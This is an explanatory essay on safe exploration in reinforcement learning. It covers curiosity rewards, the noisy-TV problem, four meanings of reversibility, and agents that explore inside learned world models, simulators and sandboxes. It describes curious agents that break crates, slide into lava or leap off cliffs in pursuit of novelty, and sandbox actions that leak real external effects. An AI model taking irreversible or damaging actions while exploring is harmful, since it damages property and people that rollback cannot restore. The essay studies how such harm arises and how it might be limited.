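# Exploring in imagination, simulators and sandboxes: can curious agents be kept from doing irreversible things?

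## Why confine a curious agent, and what counts as reversible?

Safe exploration is a research problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Such a program has to try things whose results it cannot predict, and some results are permanent. One intuitive remedy is to confine the program to a simulation or a copy while it explores, so that nothing it does there can have lasting effects, and let it into the real world only with what it has learned there.

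The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that rates how good the step was. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. Designers usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Training normally runs in *episodes*, and someone or something resets the environment to a starting state after each one.

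### A reward for the unpredicted

Task rewards are often rare. A robot that earns a point only when it delivers a crate to the right door may move at random for a very long time before it earns one, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Curiosity lets the robot learn in the meantime. In this field, the word means an extra reward, called an *intrinsic reward*, that the agent gives itself for novelty or expected learning, whatever its task.

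Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a common form of curiosity reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Alongside the policy, they trained a second neural network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. The reward was −log p(next observation | current observation, action), which is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. In practice, they used the squared error of the prediction. They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one version of the reward, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although they were not trained on the points.

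A prediction can fail for two reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of experience, and more data removes it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the environment itself, such as a coin flip, and remains however much data the agent collects. A reward for prediction error doesn't distinguish between them, which leads to the noisy-TV problem. An agent can collect reward forever by watching static on a television, because no network can learn to predict static. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated a move at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room its next step would leave it in, and it settled into stepping back and forth between two rooms. The paper's reward avoids the problem by giving the network something to predict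 that has no randomness in it. Another remedy is to use ensemble disagreement, a measure of how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ.

### The storeroom

In a simple example, a robot works in a storeroom with a raised floor that ends on one side in a ledge above bare concrete. The robot can push or pull a crate one pace at a time. The state consists of where the robot and the crates are and which crates are whole. A crate that goes over the ledge breaks, and the robot cannot repair it.

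Suppose the robot has moved crates around the middle of the floor thousands of times, so its predictions there are nearly perfect and it earns almost no curiosity reward. It has not yet tried pushing a crate into a far corner, from which it could drag the crate back, or pushing one over the ledge. Both pushes offer roughly the same curiosity reward, because the reward depends on how poorly the network predicts the result and includes no term for harm. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* that most earlier curiosity methods compute novelty only after the agent has reached the new state, and by then the crate is in pieces. If the pieces scatter differently every time, a reward for raw prediction error stays high, as it would for a noisy television, and the agent keeps being rewarded for breaking crates.

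Something similar happens in experiments. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents into a small grid world with deadly lava and with ice on which movement was partly random. The agent that sought information discovered the most of the grid but kept dying, because it slid into the lava while trying to predict the ice. An agent that sought only control over its surroundings stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave more discovery per death. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues' agent ran out of points it could reliably earn, then began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest this might be because dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience and stay novel for longer.

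Curiosity can sometimes teach an agent to avoid dying. In the study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death became "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents mostly avoided it because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. But this protection came from the way the games reset, and the storeroom doesn't reset. If the robot itself went over the ledge and lay there with nothing new to observe, a curious policy could in principle learn to avoid that, though only after losing at least one robot. Breaking one crate among fifty removes very little future novelty, so curiosity would give the robot little reason to avoid it.

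Small risks also accumulate when losses are permanent. If the chance of losing a particular crate never falls below ε per step, the chance that it is still intact after t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t. With ε at one in a thousand, that limit is about 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. In a simulated episode, a reset undoes each such loss.

Much of reinforcement learning sets such cases aside by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state, so every mistake is recoverable. The storeroom is not ergodic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption and considers agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The paper proves that, because such an agent has to keep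 trying everything, any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. When the event is destruction, the paper calls the second outcome incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever. It also concerns an ideal that practical robots do not meet, and it does not cover a robot that starts out with firm knowledge about ledges. But an agent that can learn about ledges only by acting in the real storeroom will lose crates in the process.

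Designers can write safety rules by hand, such as not going within a pace of a ledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed collision-avoidance routine that overrides its policy near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they are unlikely to be enough for an agent that runs a power grid. People can instead train a second network to recognise and block catastrophic actions. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a standard agent made around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, while a network of this kind prevented all catastrophes in simple settings and a significant fraction of them in more complex ones. Confinement is appealing because nobody has to list the hazards first.

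### Four meanings of "it can be undone"

People who defend an exploratory step by saying it can be undone may mean any of four things, which have very different requirements.

They may mean that **no real action took place**. The agent has a *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens next given a state and an action. It tries out the push in an *imagined rollout*, a sequence of states and actions that the model generates while the robot stands still. Sekar and colleagues train their exploration policy entirely on such sequences before they execute it. Strictly, there is nothing to undo, but the model has to predict correctly what happens at the ledge, even if no crate in its data has gone over one.

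"Reversible" may mean that **something restores the exact earlier state**. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the full state of a simulator or computer, and *rollback* is its later restoration. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of software agents by how far they can be undone, and lists three requirements for exact restoration: somebody recorded the prior state in full, whoever wants it back can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A physics simulator can meet all three. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) saves every coordinate, velocity and contact in a simulated scene, tests whether a robot could recover from there, then restores the scene exactly. A real storeroom doesn't meet the first requirement, since nobody has a record of a crate complete enough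 to rebuild it.

Even a perfect restoration can do damage when other people share the environment. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, made a later legitimate edit to the same file, and then restored the agent's starting copy. In all eight cases, the restoration erased the later edit. The files were small and constructed, but the mechanism is general, because restoring a snapshot reverts everything it covers, including later changes that people wanted to keep.

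A third meaning is that **the agent can act to restore the earlier state**. Pushing a crate into the corner is reversible in this sense, because the robot can drag it out again. The agent needs a *return policy*, and the environment has to permit one. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes weak from strong reversibility in planning. A policy weakly reverts an action if, from every outcome of the action, it can end in the earlier state. It strongly reverts the action if the earlier state is the only place it can end. If the floor is slippery and dragging the crate back sometimes sends it over the ledge, the return is only weak. A push that might itself send the crate over the ledge is not reversible in either sense, because the robot cannot bring the crate back from there.

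The agent also has to learn how to return to earlier states. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to return to a starting state. Before the main policy takes an action, the method checks the return policy's estimated value for that action (in the simplest case, the probability of getting back) and hands control to the return policy if the estimate is below a threshold. In a simulated puck-pushing task, this reached the same reward with half as many manual resets, and in a task where a running robot could leap off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. Some resets were still needed because an imperfect return policy can miss a dangerous state early in training. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility more directly, by recording after each action whether the earlier state recurs within K steps and keeping a running average. That average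 depends on how the current policy behaves. A robot that simply leaves crates in the corner would come to rate pushing them there as irreversible, and it would have no data about the ledge until a crate had gone over.

An agent cannot learn to undo a mistake if its environment offers no way to do so. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm, without resets, to move an object on a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they fixed a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could still reach them and the share was zero.

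The last meaning is that **somebody makes up for the damage afterwards**, which is called compensation. Database engineers have long relied on it for long-running transactions that they cannot cancel. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further action, at a bounded and knowable cost, leads to a state that the person concerned accepts as equivalent. The storeroom's owner can buy a new crate of light bulbs, but could not buy a replacement for a crate that held the only copy of an archive.

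Here, a step is *reversible* if the earlier state can be recovered, either by restoring it or by acting to return to it. An imagined push is not a step in the environment, so it is neither reversible nor irreversible. Compensating for an irreversible step does not make it reversible, however generous the compensation.

### The world goes back, the learning stays

All four meanings concern the environment, but the agent changes too, and restoring the environment does not restore the agent. Zhai and colleagues separate the state of the world from what the agent has taken in. They treat what the agent has taken in as always easy to roll back, because for their software agents it is text in the working context, which the system can cut short. This is not true of an agent that learns by adjusting the weights of a neural network. When the game-playing agents described above lost a game, the game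 world returned to its beginning, but the agents still had little curiosity about the beginning because their prediction networks retained what they had learned in earlier games.

Engineers could also restore the weights along with the world, but they rarely want to, since the purpose of exploring is to learn. Confined exploration depends on resetting the world while keeping what the robot learned. After the rollback, the simulated crate is whole again, but the robot has still learned that crates break. It also keeps everything else it learned there, including habits that were harmless only because the crates were restored.

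### Three places, two claims

Researchers have confined exploration to three kinds of place. The first is a learned world model, where the agent acts only in imagination. The second is a simulator, a program that engineers wrote to imitate a physical system and whose state they can save and restore. The third, for agents that work with software, is a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system built so that actions in it don't affect the original. For example, an agent can delete every record in a copy of the storeroom's stock database without changing the original.

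One view is that imagination, simulators and sandboxes all make exploration safe by construction. If none of the agent's actions can affect anything real, none can do real harm, however strong its curiosity or poor its judgement, and nobody has to foresee each hazard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the milder claim that the more an agent explores in simulation, the less opportunity there is for catastrophe.

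The opposing view is that confinement moves the risk elsewhere. The world model may be wrong about the ledge, and a policy may then score well in the model because of the error. The simulator may give crates more grip than real ones have. This is an example of the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave. The copied stock database may still be connected to the mail server, so that a test order goes out to a real supplier. That is an *external effect*, which rollback does not undo. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which argues for forbidding AI systems some acts outright, calls training in a sandbox the most straightforward solution to safe exploration but then objects that a gap between simulation and the world is inevitable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.

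Part of the disagreement is over where exploration ends. If it ends with training in the simulator, a robot can make a million attempts without breaking a real crate. Some people also count the robot's first afternoon in a real storeroom, so their total includes any damage done there by a policy that has never encountered a real ledge.

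## How does an agent explore inside a learned world model?

To explore in imagination, the storeroom robot needs a curiosity reward for pushes it has not made yet. Prediction error can't provide one, because it compares a prediction with a real outcome, which an imagined push doesn't have. The usual solution is to reward ensemble disagreement.

### From surprise to disagreement

The older idea, rewarding surprise, goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed two such rewards in 1991, according to *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018). One rewarded an agent for the errors of its predictive model, and the other for the model's learning progress, meaning how much the errors shrank. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds on the second. After every training update, the agent's reward is the total improvement in the model's predictions over all the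 steps it has taken so far. An agent watching television static soon gets no reward, because the errors stop shrinking. But the agent still has to take a step, see the result and train on it before it can calculate the reward.

In 1997, Schmidhuber described an agent with two modules that bet against each other. When they agreed on an experiment but predicted different outcomes, the agent ran it, and the loser gave its stake to the winner. Query by committee, a method from 1992, similarly uses disagreement to choose training data for classifiers. Several classifiers judge each unlabelled example, and a person labels the ones on which they disagree.

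Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) applied the committee method to curiosity in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. They trained five networks to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Each network started from different random weights and trained on a different random resample of the agent's experience. Where the agent has been often, all five have had enough data to make similar predictions. Where it has never been, training has not made their predictions similar. The reward is the spread among the predictions. Calculating it doesn't require the true next state, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before it moves.

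The researchers tried this on a real robot arm with a few objects on a table. The policy looked at an image and chose where to push or grasp. Because the reward was an ordinary function of the action, the researchers could compute directly how to change the action to increase the reward, instead of relying on trial and error. In tests with objects the arm had not encountered in training, about 67% of its moves touched something, against 17% for random moves and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The arm planned only one move ahead because predicting images over many steps was still too hard. It also needed a person to put objects back whenever none were left in front of it.

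Shyam and colleagues, working at the same time, looked further ahead. Their algorithm, MAX, trains an exploration policy inside an imagined version of the environment. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble generates each imagined step, and the reward for that step is the disagreement among all the members. The agent then acts in the real environment, the ensemble trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats. They call this *active* exploration, as opposed to *reactive* exploration, in which the agent finds something new by chance and is then rewarded for going back to it.

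On a chain of 50 states, in which the left and right controls were swapped in about half the states, MAX had tried every possible move after around 15 episodes. Two reactive methods had tried 40% of the moves after 60 episodes, but they also had to pursue the task reward, which put them at a disadvantage. A fairer test used a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. One baseline used the same disagreement measure as MAX but learned only from past experience, without imagined rollouts. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which time the reactive methods were about halfway.

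The paper also reports that MAX values a plan as if the ensemble would learn nothing while the plan is carried out. In the chain, this led it to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states instead of visits to many different ones. Any agent that holds its ensemble fixed while it imagines can make the same mistake.

### Plan2Explore, step by step

MAX works from a short list of numbers describing the state, such as positions and speeds. Plan2Explore, built by Sekar and colleagues, works from camera images. It begins with a few episodes of random movement and then repeats a cycle.

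First, the agent trains the world model on everything it has stored. An *encoder* turns each 64-by-64-pixel colour image into a list of features. The model combines these features with its previous state and the last action to form a new *latent state*, a compact summary of the situation. Latent states are recurrent, meaning each one depends on the one before, so they can carry information the current image doesn't show, such as a crate that has just gone out of view.

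The model learns to compute the latent state in two ways, one using the new image and the other using only the previous state and action. Training pushes the state predicted without the image towards the one computed with it. A *decoder* also has to rebuild the image from the latent state, so that the state keeps the information that matters. Once the prediction is good, the model can generate imagined rollouts without new images. These rollouts stay in the compact latent space, so a computer can produce thousands of them in parallel without generating any images.

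Next, the agent trains five small networks on the same data, each with different initial random weights and a different data order. Each network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the features of the next image. These *one-step predictors* only score the rollout and don't help generate it. The score is how much their predictions disagree.

Then the agent trains its exploration policy, using a method from Dreamer, an earlier agent by Danijar Hafner and others. The method adds an *actor* network, which is the policy and chooses an action in each latent state, and a *value* network, which estimates the sum of future rewards from that state on. The computer encodes a stored image and runs the actor forward from there inside the world model, with the predictors' disagreement as its reward at each imagined step. Because the world model, the predictors and the actor are all neural networks,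 the computer can work backwards from the imagined reward to every weight in the actor and adjust each one in the direction that raises the total.

The value network matters because rollouts are short. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) trained a simulated car with a later version of Dreamer, imagining 15 steps ahead with a discount γ of 0.99. If every step gave the same reward, about 86% of the discounted total (0.99^15) would come after the rollout ends, and the value network would have to estimate that part.

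Finally, the robot runs the policy in the real environment, because only real steps provide new data, and adds the new episodes to its dataset. Training on these episodes makes the five predictors agree more about the places the robot has just visited. Those places then give less reward, so the actor learns to go elsewhere.

### Novelty before and after arrival

Sekar and colleagues use the term *retrospective novelty* for novelty that an agent can score only after reaching a state. For example, an agent that pushes a crate into a far corner and is rewarded for the surprise learns to do it again. By the time it returns, the corner is no longer new, and the agent has to unlearn the habit. With *expected novelty*, the agent scores states it has only imagined, so it can learn to push a crate into the corner before any crate has been there.

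To find out how much this matters, they built a comparison agent that used the same disagreement reward but could plan only one step beyond the states in its store. After a million steps of exploration and a little practice on each of eight tasks, it averaged 259 points, against 644 for the full agent. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, it scored 80, against 698. Since both agents used the same reward, the gap comes from how far ahead they could plan.

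In the storeroom, this means the robot can compute the novelty of pushing a crate over the ledge while the crate is still whole. The robot may still push it, because Plan2Explore computes novelty in order to seek it. A designer who wanted caution could penalize the same novelty instead of rewarding it.

### Five predictions of one feature

Write μₖ for the prediction of the k-th network, K for the number of networks and μ̄ for the average of their predictions. The disagreement for taking action a in state s is then the variance

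D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Suppose one feature measures how far along the wall a crate ends up, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot considers a push by a shelf where it has worked for weeks and a push into a corner where it has never been.

| | Five predictions | Average | Sum of squared differences | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar shelf | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
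| Unseen corner | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.095 |

The average prediction is 0.50 in both places, so a robot that kept only the average could not tell them apart. The disagreement is 1,900 times larger in the corner. Pathak and colleagues divide by K instead of K − 1 when computing the variance, which gives 0.00004 and 0.076 and the same ratio. In Plan2Explore the predictors output 1,024 features, each with its own variance, and Sekar and colleagues multiply the result by 10,000 because this improved performance in some environments.

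### Why disagreement approximates information

An agent that explores in order to learn should choose the action whose result will teach it the most. The statistician Dennis Lindley formalised this in 1956 as *expected information gain*, the amount that an experiment will, on average, reveal about something unknown. For a curious agent the unknown is w, the right set of parameters for its predictor, and the experiment is a single action. If h is the next image's features, the expected gain is

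I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty about what the robot will see next. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the right parameters were known. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part.

MAX computes its reward, the information gain, as the entropy of the predictors' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose a crate on a slippery patch will slide either left or right. If every predictor puts the chance of each at 50%, the average prediction has one bit of entropy, but so does each individual prediction, and the gain is zero. The predictors already agree that the patch is random, so another push would teach the robot nothing. If instead half the predictors are certain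 of left and the other half are certain of right, the average is still 50% and its entropy is still one bit. But each individual prediction now has zero entropy, so the gain is one bit. One push will show which half is right. For continuous states, MAX uses a related kind of entropy that is easier to calculate.

Plan2Explore simplifies this further by having each predictor output a bell curve centred on μₖ, with the same fixed width σ for all of them. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so the second term is the same for every state and action, and the agent can ignore it. The agent can therefore maximise the gain by maximising the entropy of the five curves taken together, which grows as their centres move apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the centres instead.

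Disagreement is nearly proportional to information gain when the centres are close together. Let V be the variance of the centres, dividing by K. When the curves overlap heavily, together they look much like one slightly wider bell curve, and the gain for a single feature is roughly ½ ln(1 + V/σ²) nats. With σ = 1, this comes to about 0.037 for the corner and 0.00002 for the shelf, which is close to half of V in both cases. When the centres are very far apart, one observation can at most identify which of the five predictors is right, which is worth ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. V can grow without limit, so the reward overstates the value of extreme disagreements.

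The fixed width also prevents the predictor from accounting for differences in noise. In the rough formula V is divided by σ², so the same disagreement counts for less in a noisy place than in a quiet one. According to Sekar and colleagues, the reward still measures the information gained about the average outcome. The predictors in MAX estimate the noise separately for each state and action, although MAX was deliberately made less sensitive to those estimates.

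### Why static stops paying

If one feature of a noisy television is randomly 0 or 1 with equal chance at every step, the best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The squared error, and therefore the reward for prediction error, stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

Disagreement behaves differently because the predictors are compared with each other, not with the screen. If each one trains on its own resample of n glimpses, each learns to predict an average close to 0.5, and chance differences between the resamples give their predictions a variance of about 0.25/n. That is 0.0025 after 100 glimpses and 0.000025 after 10,000. The agent watches the static for a while, as it would anything new, then stops as the disagreement shrinks. This assumes that the networks learn the average, which is easier for one number than for a whole picture.

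Pathak and colleagues tested the disagreement reward with images of handwritten digits. In this test, an image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After plenty of training, the prediction-error reward was still higher for the 1s, so an agent would have gone on preferring them. The disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both. In a simulated maze where the agent had to find a goal, the two rewards did about equally well until the researchers added a television and let the agent change channels. Disagreement then did better, as it did in Atari games that sometimes repeated the player's previous move, the kind of randomness that had kept Burda and colleagues' agent stepping back and forth in a doorway.

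Shyam and colleagues tested MAX with a similar trap by making the first state of their chain random. This slowed MAX's exploration, but it still explored the chain. They also added noise to every state in their continuous environments, where the method that rewarded prediction error did poorly.

### Twenty tasks without a reward

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore in 2020 on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to balance poles, swing pendulums, walk or run. The agent saw only images and explored for 3.5 million simulator steps with no task reward. The researchers then revealed the reward function for a task, used it to label the stored experience, and trained a new policy for that task entirely in imagination. They call the result *zero-shot* performance because the agent takes no further steps in the environment before the test.

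The experiments compared Plan2Explore with three other agents: one that moved at random; Curiosity, a prediction-error agent rebuilt around the same world model; and Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout and served as an upper benchmark. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the best possible score is about 1,000.

| Average score | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random | Dreamer (sees rewards) |
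|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 tasks, 3.5 million steps | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Few-shot, 8 tasks, 1 million steps plus 150,000 with reward | 644 | 538 | 155 | 700 |

Without knowing in advance what the tasks would be, Plan2Explore scored about 81% of Dreamer's average. After 150 episodes of practice on each task, it scored about 92%. It beat Dreamer on one task, in which a one-legged robot has to hop, scoring 433 to Dreamer's 337.

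Results varied considerably by task. Among the three agents that explored without a reward, Plan2Explore had the best zero-shot score on ten of the 20 tasks, Curiosity on six, and random movement on four. Three of those four involved a simulated finger that spins or turns an object, and on the hardest of them random movement scored 464 and Plan2Explore 271. Each result is based on only three training runs. The researchers also compared Plan2Explore with MAX, which averaged 210 in the few-shot test. They had to adapt MAX to images themselves, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it works on the low-dimensional states it was designed for.

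The advantage of exploring without a goal was clearest when the task changed. The researchers trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forward, then tested what it had learned on running backward and on flipping in either direction. On these new tasks, it did about as badly as an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks, presumably because its curiosity had already led it to try many kinds of movement.

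### Reaching a picture

Plan2Explore still needs somebody to write a reward function for each task. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the reward function with a picture of the desired result. Its agent, LEXA, trains two policies inside one world model. The *explorer* is much like Plan2Explore's and maximises disagreement. The *achiever* receives a goal image, picked at random from images the agent has seen, and practises reaching it in imagination. It also practises in the environment, to correct errors in the model.

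The achiever's reward depends on how close it is to the goal, which is hard to measure. Comparing the latent state with the goal image works when the goal is a body pose. When a robot arm has to move a block, the arm dominates the comparison, and the achiever learns to put the arm in the right place and ignore the block. A second measure addresses this with a network, trained only on imagined rollouts, that estimates how many steps separate two situations. Because the arm can change position in a few steps, the block counts for more in this estimate.

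Researchers tested LEXA on 40 goal images in four simulated settings. Using the step-counting measure, it reached 37.5% of the goals in a kitchen with cupboards, a kettle and a light switch, where no earlier method got above 0.23%. It reached 69% in a setting with two blocks and two bins, against 35% for the best earlier method. The direct comparison worked better for body poses, with success rates of 73% for a two-legged walker and 56% for a four-legged robot. Without the explorer, the agent never discovered the more interesting tasks in the block setting. Earlier methods had mostly chosen goals from states they had already visited or similar ones, so they stayed close to what they knew.

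Mendonca and colleagues also ran LEXA on several of Plan2Explore's tasks, using images that matched the reward functions. LEXA scored 937 to Plan2Explore's 66 on one reaching task and 957 to 331 at making the walker stand, but scored slightly lower at balancing a pole. The researchers stopped LEXA's training early for these comparisons, which may have inflated its scores. The two agents explore in very similar ways, so much of the difference probably comes from what each did with the data. Plan2Explore's weakest scores may therefore reflect its task training more than its exploration.

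### Flies, cameras and cars

Researchers have since used disagreement in a range of fields, sometimes without planning. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of how fruit flies explore, tests Pathak's reward and MAX's measure among other curiosity signals, but it uses MAX's measure as an ordinary reward, without planning inside the model. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a robot whose world model supplies an extra curiosity signal that steers the robot towards experiences that will improve its vision model.

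Driving is a harder test, because a curious driver can do a lot of damage. Khanzada and Kwon trained a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rewarded it only for disagreement among its eight predictors. It drove around one small town for 500,000 steps, about 14 hours at ten steps a second. They then stopped all training and tested the exploration policy on fixed routes in that town and in one it had never seen. A drive succeeded if the car completed the route without colliding, committing a lane violation, leaving the road or driving the wrong way.

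| Curiosity reward | Success in the training town | Success in the new town |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Prediction error | 62.6% | 48.6% |
| Random network distillation | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Burda and colleagues used random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. All three agents had the same world model and the same number of steps, so the difference in their results comes from the reward. After 10,000 further steps with a task reward for avoiding collisions, the disagreement agent succeeded on 94.8% of drives in the new town. An agent trained on the task reward from the start, for 510,000 steps, succeeded on 88.4%. For lane following in the new town, random network distillation did slightly better than disagreement, with 95.0% against 93.7%.

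A car rewarded only for novelty may have learned to stay in its lane because of how the episodes ended. The simulator stopped each one at the first collision, lane violation or wrong turn into oncoming traffic, and the world model learned to predict these endings. A drive that ends early collects less novelty than one that continues, so the policy could earn more reward by keeping to the rules, much as Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents avoided dying because it sent them back to a familiar start. If so, the researchers supplied some knowledge of driving through the stopping rules, although they did not reward good driving directly.

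Khanzada and Kwon are cautious about how far their result generalizes. They tested only one pair of towns and did not try the policy on a real vehicle. The car saw a simplified image in which the simulator had already labelled every object, and it could choose from only nine combinations of steering and throttle, with no brake. After 14 hours of practice, it still failed about one drive in four. Whenever it collided with something during practice, the simulator restarted it at a random point in the town.

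## Why must an agent that explores in imagination still act in the real world?

Nearly all of Plan2Explore's cycle is training, which the storeroom robot could do while parked against a wall. But in line 9 of Sekar and colleagues' algorithm, the agent executes its exploration policy in the environment to add to its data. At that step, the robot pushes a real crate as it had planned in imagination.

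*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), a study of agents that play Atari games, explains that an agent with an accurate world model can usually improve its policy entirely in imagination and needs the environment only to build that model. Building the model is the whole purpose of a curious agent's exploration, so such an agent still depends heavily on the environment.

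### What imagination cannot add

A computer generates an imagined rollout from random numbers and the weights that the world model learned from stored experience. The random numbers are unrelated to the storeroom, so a rollout can't contain any information about it that the robot didn't already have.

This follows from a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use it to explain why language models often get worse when they train on their own output. They don't discuss imagined rollouts, but the theorem covers any calculation on stored data. Let X be the true behaviour of the storeroom, D the robot's data, R the random numbers, and Z anything that the computer calculates from D and R. Then

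I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; Z) is the *mutual information* between X and Z, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. To see why, consider how much D and Z together reveal about X. Anyone who has D learns nothing more about X from Z, so the two together reveal exactly as much as D alone. They must also reveal at least as much as Z alone. Z therefore can't reveal more than D does.

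The limit rises only if something new comes in from outside. If S is an outside signal, the inequality becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the last term is what S reveals about X beyond what D already did. For the robot, S could be the result of a real push, or a warehouse worker's answer to a question.

Imagination is still useful, because the agent can use it to work out what its data imply. Suppose the robot has learned that crates slide half a metre on a wet floor, and that a wet patch lies beside the ledge. A rollout can combine these facts to predict that a crate will slide to the ledge, even if no crate in the data has done so. But if the robot has no data on falling objects, it can only guess what happens after that.

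In a robot manipulation experiment, *WoVR+* (2026) trained a world model on 500 rollouts from the environment, generated 512 imagined ones, and kept only the successes, which left 401 original and 480 imagined rollouts. Training on the imagined successes helped, but less so when the starting positions varied at random. The paper calls the imagined successes useful but incomplete supervision.

### Agreement without evidence

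Training the predictors on imagined pushes would spare the crates, but it would teach the robot nothing new about the unseen corner, where the five predictions were far apart. Suppose the world model predicts 0.5 there, and the robot imagines a thousand pushes and trains all five predictors on the results. They will all move to about 0.5 and their disagreement will almost vanish, although the real crate might end up at 0.9. Without that disagreement, the robot could no longer tell that it doesn't know what happens in the corner.

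Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in a language model trained to judge whether replies met a user's requirements. They repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts, with no outside standard to check them against. It accepted fewer replies each time, until it rejected almost all of them, although the replies had not changed.

Plan2Explore avoids this problem by training its world model and predictors only on stored episodes from the environment. The predictors' disagreement about the corner therefore falls only when the robot collects relevant real data, usually by going there. The policy keeps seeking out any remaining disagreement. Sekar and colleagues expect none to remain once the agent has explored the whole environment, which in the storeroom includes the drop beyond the ledge.

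Planning in imagination can greatly reduce how often an agent explores in the real world, but it does not make the things it tries there any safer. BayesExp and Inq, two theoretical agents discussed by Cohen and colleagues, calculate in advance how much they expect to learn from exploring. They explore less and less over time, because there is only a finite amount to learn. But the paper's theorem still applies to both, so they too end up destroyed or incapacitated.

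### Discoveries and deaths on a grid

The grid-world study by Mantiuk and colleagues measures the harm of real visits, because it counts how often an agent dies as well as how many states it discovers. The agent starts in a corner room and must leave through a gap between walls and lava. Beyond the gap is a larger area, which it can reach by a shortcut across slippery ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

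The researchers compared several rewards. *Novelty* is high in states the agent has rarely visited. *Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's predictions. *Empowerment* measures how much the agent's choice of action determines where it ends up, so it is low on ice. They also combined information gain and empowerment by adding or multiplying them.

They gave these rewards to two kinds of agent. One, a *tabular* agent, counted how often each action had led from one position and heading to another, and used the counts as its world model. Each tabular agent ran for 10,000 steps, in five separate rounds. The other, a version of Dreamer, saw only images of its immediate surroundings, had to learn its own description of the state, and explored for up to a million steps.

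When rewarded for information gain alone, the tabular agent kept sliding into the lava. When rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment, it still explored most of the grid, but it avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. With empowerment alone, Dreamer explored its whole starting room but never got through the gap, although it did with the other rewards. Combining the rewards also helped Dreamer, but less than it helped the tabular agent.

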